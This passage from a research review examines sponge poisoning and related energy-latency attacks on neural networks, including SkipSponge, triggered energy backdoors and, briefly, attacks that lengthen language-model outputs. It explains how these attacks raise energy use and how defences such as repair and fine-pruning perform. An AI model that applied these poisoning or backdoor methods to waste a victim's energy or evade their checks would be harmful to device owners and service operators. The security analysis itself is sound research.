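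The behaviour of ReLU gives the conjecture some support. A ReLU neuron that fires on every picture passes its weighted sum along unchanged, so a network full of such neurons behaves more like a linear model, with fewer sharp bends in its boundaries. But Cinà and colleagues did not measure the smoothness of the sponge models or compare the sizes of their weights. They also reported a single figure for each setting, without the variation between training runs. On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the stronger attack slightly reduced accuracy, so the gains on CelebA may depend on how well the clean models were trained.

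### Attacking a model that has an energy limit

A customer who checks energy use against a limit, as well as checking accuracy, is harder to fool. The attacker can respond by choosing a smaller sponge weight, which adds less energy use but keeps the model under the limit. Cinà and colleagues argue that customers would also struggle to set a strict limit, because the clean models' energy ratios ranged from 0.627 to 0.767 depending on the network and the data. A customer who has not trained a clean version of the model does not know which value to expect.

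This shows that a limit can reduce the damage from the attack even if it fails to expose it. With a maximum ratio of 0.80, the attacker could raise the energy use of ResNet18 on CIFAR10 by only 7%. The same limit would allow a 28% increase for VGG16 on CelebA, because the clean model has a much lower ratio.

An attacker could use a trigger to get around the check. Cinà and colleagues proposed a sponge attack that raises energy use only on pictures containing a particular pattern, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* reports that later researchers built such backdoors. A customer who measures energy on ordinary pictures would see normal values. But the attacker would lose the original attack's main convenience, because they would have to keep supplying pictures with the trigger.

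### How much harm the attack can do

The energy ratio cannot exceed 1, so sponge poisoning can at most cancel the savings from zero-skipping. For VGG16 on CelebA, the maximum increase is a factor of 1.59. The attack achieved 1.57, so a better optimization method could not make this model use much more energy on the simulated chip. On hardware that does not skip zeros, the ratio is already 1 and the attack has no savings to remove.

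An increase of 23% to 57% is still far more than sponge examples achieve on image classifiers, where te Lintelo and colleagues put the increase at 3% at most. The effect on a device depends on how much of its energy the network uses. A 57% increase would cut battery life by 36% if the network used all of the device's energy, and would raise total consumption by about 11% if it used a fifth. Cinà and colleagues mention wearable health monitors and self-driving cars as possible targets, along with web services that an attacker could overwhelm with fewer requests. If processing time also rose by 57%, 64 requests would load a service as much as 100 normally do.

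That assumption is uncertain because the preprint's tables contain simulated energy but no measured delays. Cinà and colleagues infer that predictions slow down because the chip has more operations to perform and may heat up enough to reduce its own speed, as Shumailov and colleagues had observed with sponge examples. Skipping zeros made Albericio and colleagues' accelerator about 1.37 times faster on average, so an attack that eliminated every zero would slow it by about the same factor. This gives a rough estimate of the delay from the extra operations alone. A delay of that size could matter to a car that has to react in traffic, but would rarely make a photo application unusable.

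The preprint's abstract overstates the damage when it says that sponge poisoning "can almost completely vanish the effect of hardware accelerators". The energy ratio compares a chip only with the same chip when it does not skip zeros, but accelerators save energy in other ways too. Cinà and colleagues cite one accelerator, Eyeriss, that used a tenth of the energy of conventional graphics processors. The abstract of the 2025 journal version omits the quoted claim and says only that the attack is effective.

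## Repairing sponge-poisoned models and testing the attack elsewhere

A customer who discovers that a model wastes energy can replace it or try to repair it. Cinà and colleagues tested a repair that runs the attacker's method in reverse.

### Reversing the energy term

The attack subtracts the energy estimate E from the training objective, so training makes more neurons fire. The repair adds E instead:

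L(D, w) + (repair weight) × E(P, w)

P is again a small part of the training data, 5% in these experiments. Cinà and colleagues started from the sponge models with the highest energy use and fine-tuned each for 100 epochs.

| Images | Network | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, sponge | Energy ratio, repaired | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 92.3% | 90.4% |
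| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 77.1% | 78.7% |

On CelebA, the repaired models use less energy than the clean ones. On CIFAR10, the repair recovers 88% of the savings that the attack removed. It recovers much less on traffic signs, 55% for ResNet18 and 18% for VGG16.

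The repair weight may explain much of this. It was equal to the attacker's sponge weight on CelebA, two fifths of it on CIFAR10, a fifth for ResNet18 on GTSRB and a tenth for VGG16 on GTSRB. The recovered savings fall in the same order. A larger weight might have repaired the GTSRB traffic-sign models better, although Cinà and colleagues found that large weights save energy but reduce accuracy. If the penalty is too strong, some neurons may stop firing.

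The main objection to the repair is the amount of computation it needs. It takes 100 epochs, as long as the original training, and models that Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned for only a few epochs used more energy or were less accurate than clean ones. A customer who outsourced training for lack of computing power cannot run the repair, so Cinà and colleagues advise discarding the model. The customer could pay a second company to repair it, but that company could train a new one for about the same price.

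### Using the same penalty to save energy

The CelebA results suggest that the penalty could be useful in ordinary training. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption of Deep Learning Models by Energy-Aware Training* (2023), Lazzaro, Cinà, Biggio and four colleagues applied it to all the training data from the start. They used the same two networks and three datasets as the sponge paper, and for each combination chose the settings that saved the most energy while keeping accuracy within 3% of ordinary training.

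Estimated energy use fell by 7% to 28%. The best result was for ResNet18 on GTSRB, where the energy ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, the ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.53, but accuracy also fell, from 91% to 88%. As with the attack, most of the change was in ReLU and max pooling layers, which limits how much energy the method can save.

These experiments also cast doubt on Cinà and colleagues' conjecture that sponge models were more accurate on CelebA because they used more of their neurons. Energy-aware training made fewer neurons fire but also raised accuracy on CelebA, from 76% to 78% for ResNet18 and from 77% to 78% for VGG16. The repaired models were also more accurate than the clean ones. It seems more likely that the clean CelebA models were poorly tuned and that almost any extra penalty helped.

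Energy-aware training does not protect against a dishonest trainer, who can leave it out. It also gives a later attacker more energy savings to undo. An attack could make a model with a ratio of 0.53 use 1.89 times as much energy, compared with 1.49 times for a model with a ratio of 0.67.

### Measurements on phones

All these energy figures come from a simulator. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, compact networks designed for mobile devices, on CIFAR10, assuming the attacker controlled 25% of the training data. An Android app then ran clean and sponge models through the same long classification task, with the phones in flight mode and their screens dimmed. One phone had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's latest processor, and the other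 an older Snapdragon 845.

The table shows results for the highest sponge weight Wang and colleagues tested on each network. The power and run-time figures leave out the first ten rounds of the task, which they recorded separately because the newer phone slows down as it heats up.

| Network | Processor | Battery used, clean model | Battery used, sponge model | Change in power | Change in run time |
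|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 8 Gen 1 | 16% | 21% | +12% | −9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 845 | 16% | 18% | +1% | −2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 Gen 1 | 16% | 20% | −1% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 845 | 14% | 16% | −3% | +4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works on the newer processor and that more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable. The battery readings support this, but the power and run-time measurements do not. Energy is power multiplied by time. For MobileNetV3 on the 8 Gen 1, power rose 12% and run time fell 9%, so energy use rose only about 2%. Measured by the battery indicator, the rise was almost a third. For MobileNetV2 on the same phone, power and run time barely changed, yet battery use rose by a quarter. Both measures are rough because the battery level is reported in whole percentages and the power figures rely on the phone's own sensors.

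It is also unclear whether these processors skip zeros in a network's activations. Wang and colleagues cite Samsung's Exynos 9820 as evidence that phone chips do something similar, since it is about three times as efficient when 75% of a network's weights are zero. But that is another manufacturer's chip, and sponge poisoning targets zeros in the activations, not the weights.

Paul and Kourtellis found clearer effects on cheaper phones in 2023. Te Lintelo and colleagues report that sponge poisoning in that study lengthened processing time by 13% on average and drained the battery 15% faster on low-end devices. They also point out that five zero-skipping chips cited in earlier sponge research had run only in simulation.

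### SkipSponge: changing a finished model

Sponge poisoning requires control over training. te Lintelo and colleagues published an alternative, SkipSponge, in the *ITU Journal on Future and Evolving Technologies* in September 2025. It changes an already trained model. The attacker could be an employee, or someone who downloads a popular model and uploads a tampered copy.

SkipSponge changes biases, which are constants that neurons add to their weighted sums before the activation function. Suppose a neuron's sums for three pictures, with the bias included, are −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. With ReLU, it fires only on the third. If the attacker raises its bias by 0.3, the sums become −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and it fires on the second and third.

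The attacker first runs a few pictures through the model to find the biases whose sums are lowest on average, since these produce the most zeros. The attacker then raises these biases one at a time in small steps, checking accuracy and energy use after each step. If accuracy falls below a chosen limit or energy use drops, the attacker undoes the last step and moves on to the next bias. Most of the increase in energy use comes from the first few layers, where each bias affects many outputs.

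SkipSponge needs very little data. With 1% of CIFAR10's training images, it raised VGG16's energy use by 4.0% and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 89%. With only five images, it raised energy use by 3.3%.

te Lintelo and colleagues compared SkipSponge with sponge poisoning, using the original sponge code, and allowed SkipSponge to reduce accuracy by up to five percentage points. SkipSponge added between 1.4% and 13.1% to energy use. It did better than sponge poisoning on networks that generate or reconstruct images. For an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, the increase on handwritten digits was 13.1%, compared with 4.4% for sponge poisoning.

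Sponge poisoning was far stronger than SkipSponge on classifiers of colour photographs. It increased energy use on CIFAR10 by 22.6% for ResNet18 and 32.6% for VGG16, close to the original paper's results. SkipSponge increased it by 3.0% and 4.0%, respectively. SkipSponge also lowered ResNet18's accuracy by five points, compared with one point for sponge poisoning. When the researchers limited SkipSponge to the same one-point loss, its energy increase fell to 2.1%.

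However, SkipSponge is harder to notice. In VGG16 trained on CIFAR10, sponge poisoning raised the share of positive outputs by 10% to 50% in every layer, and in places more than 99% of outputs were positive. SkipSponge did not change the share in some layers and often changed it by only a few percentage points in others.

Both attacks need a model that produces zeros. Te Lintelo and colleagues checked this by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Its outputs are almost never exactly zero, so even the clean models ran close to their maximum energy use. Switching to LeakyReLU would therefore stop a sponge attack only by giving up the energy savings that the attack targets.

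### Cheaper defences

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested several defences that avoid full retraining, which would answer the objection that the original repair takes too many resources. They tested them against both attacks, beginning with parameter perturbation, which adds random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers or clips extreme values. Even when they strengthened this defence until the model lost 5% of its accuracy, it had almost no effect on energy use.

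A defender who knows how sponge attacks work could lower the biases directly. On VGG16 with CIFAR10, subtracting random amounts from the biases reduced SkipSponge's effect from 4.0% to 0.4%, but reduced the effect of sponge poisoning only from 32.6% to 32.3%. Sponge poisoning changes weights throughout the network, so correcting the biases undoes little of it.

In fine-pruning, the defender sets some of the model's parameters to zero and then briefly retrains it to recover accuracy. In the version adapted to sponge attacks, te Lintelo and colleagues removed only positive biases and retrained for 5% of the original number of epochs. The table shows the energy increase that remained. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

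| Network | Images | SkipSponge, before | SkipSponge, after | Sponge poisoning, before | Sponge poisoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Handwritten digits | 13.1% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 31.6% |
| VGG16 | GTSRB | 6.5% | 4.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.9% | 38.6% | 37.8% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
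| ResNet18 | GTSRB | 3.6% | 3.8% | 13.6% | 12.5% |

Against SkipSponge, the defence sometimes helped without reducing accuracy, and ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 87% to 91%. Against sponge poisoning, it could lower accuracy without improving energy use, as it did for VGG16 on GTSRB, where accuracy fell from 74% to 51%. On StarGAN, a network that edits photographs of faces, fine-pruning removed most of SkipSponge's effect but visibly damaged the pictures.

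Fine-tuning with strong regularization could cancel the energy increase, but whenever it weakened an attack, it also lowered accuracy. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning might recover the accuracy, but this would require more computation, which is what made the original repair unattractive.

In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) report better results from pruning. They poisoned small networks that recognize activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, then removed 10% to 50% of the weights or neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons lowered energy use and delay considerably with little loss of accuracy, and removing individual weights preserved accuracy better. According to a survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), pruning reduced the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times.

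The measurements are too weak to support that figure. Hasan and colleagues ran everything on one desktop computer and estimated its electricity use with a program called CodeCarbon. Some readings were so small that they appear as zero in the graphs, and the researchers acknowledge that the energy differences were marginal and that the clean model's results varied between runs. A fourfold overhead is also much more than losing zero-skipping could cause in the image networks above, even on a chip designed to skip zeros. Pruning may still work, but it needs to be tested on suitable hardware.

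Detection may be more practical than repair. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes activation sparsity as a possible warning signal. A customer can count zero activations in software, without a special chip. A ReLU layer with over 99% positive outputs would look odd even without a clean model for comparison. SkipSponge's smaller changes would be easier to miss, but they also waste less energy on these classifiers.

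### Energy backdoors

In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) built the triggered sponge attack that Cinà and colleagues had proposed. The trigger is a gradual pattern laid over the whole image.

The attack trains the network in two phases. In the first, the attacker puts pictures with the trigger in an extra class, so that the network learns to distinguish them from ordinary pictures. To make triggered pictures use more energy, the training objective rewards neuron activations on them and penalizes activations on ordinary pictures. In the second phase, the attacker removes the extra class and fine-tunes the network to give triggered pictures their correct labels, while keeping the same reward and penalty.

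The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks*, by four of the same researchers, compares this backdoor with ordinary sponge poisoning, based on estimates of average energy use in millijoules.

| Network | Images | Clean model | Sponge poisoning | Backdoor, ordinary pictures | Backdoor, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 50.57 | 50.88 | 50.39 | 50.98 |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.86 | 51.30 | 51.46 | 52.15 |
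| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR10 | 82.23 | 83.03 | 82.81 | 83.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.34 | 84.29 | 83.96 | 84.89 |

The trigger works, but it adds only 1.1% to 1.4% to the backdoored model's energy use. In three of the four cases the model also uses more energy than a clean one on ordinary pictures, which partly defeats the purpose. MobileNetV2's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 73% for the clean model to 61% for the backdoored model on triggered pictures. An attacker who can choose the inputs may not need a backdoor. Pictures of almost uniform colour made the clean ResNet18 use more energy than the trigger did, although they are much easier to spot.

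More surprisingly, ordinary sponge poisoning added only 0.6% for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, compared with the 22.6% that te Lintelo and colleagues measured. The clean model in the survey had an energy ratio of 0.87, not 0.75, so the attack could add at most 15%, but this leaves most of the gap unexplained. The training procedure may also matter. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 models with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, whereas Cinà and colleagues started at 0.1. If so, the strength of sponge poisoning depends heavily on how the attacker trains the model.

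### Spiking networks and language models

Extra activity is especially harmful to the efficiency of spiking neural networks because the chips that run them use almost no energy when no neuron sends a pulse. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos crafted inputs that raised the number of operations to between 1.5 and 2.6 times the normal level while leaving at least 98% of the networks' answers unchanged. Adding a single fixed pattern to every input raised the number to only 1.09 to 1.24 times normal, but the attacker needs to compute that pattern only once. The researchers converted these counts into energy using published figures for Intel's Loihi chip. Both attacks change the inputs without altering training.

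Language models are vulnerable in another way, because they repeat their calculation for every token they produce. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes NMTSloth, an attack on translation systems that alters a few characters or words to make the model less likely to produce the token that ends its output. Similar attacks alter images to make models that describe them write more. None of these attacks depends on zero-skipping, so the ceiling that limits sponge poisoning does not apply to them. A service can still contain the damage by limiting the length of each answer.
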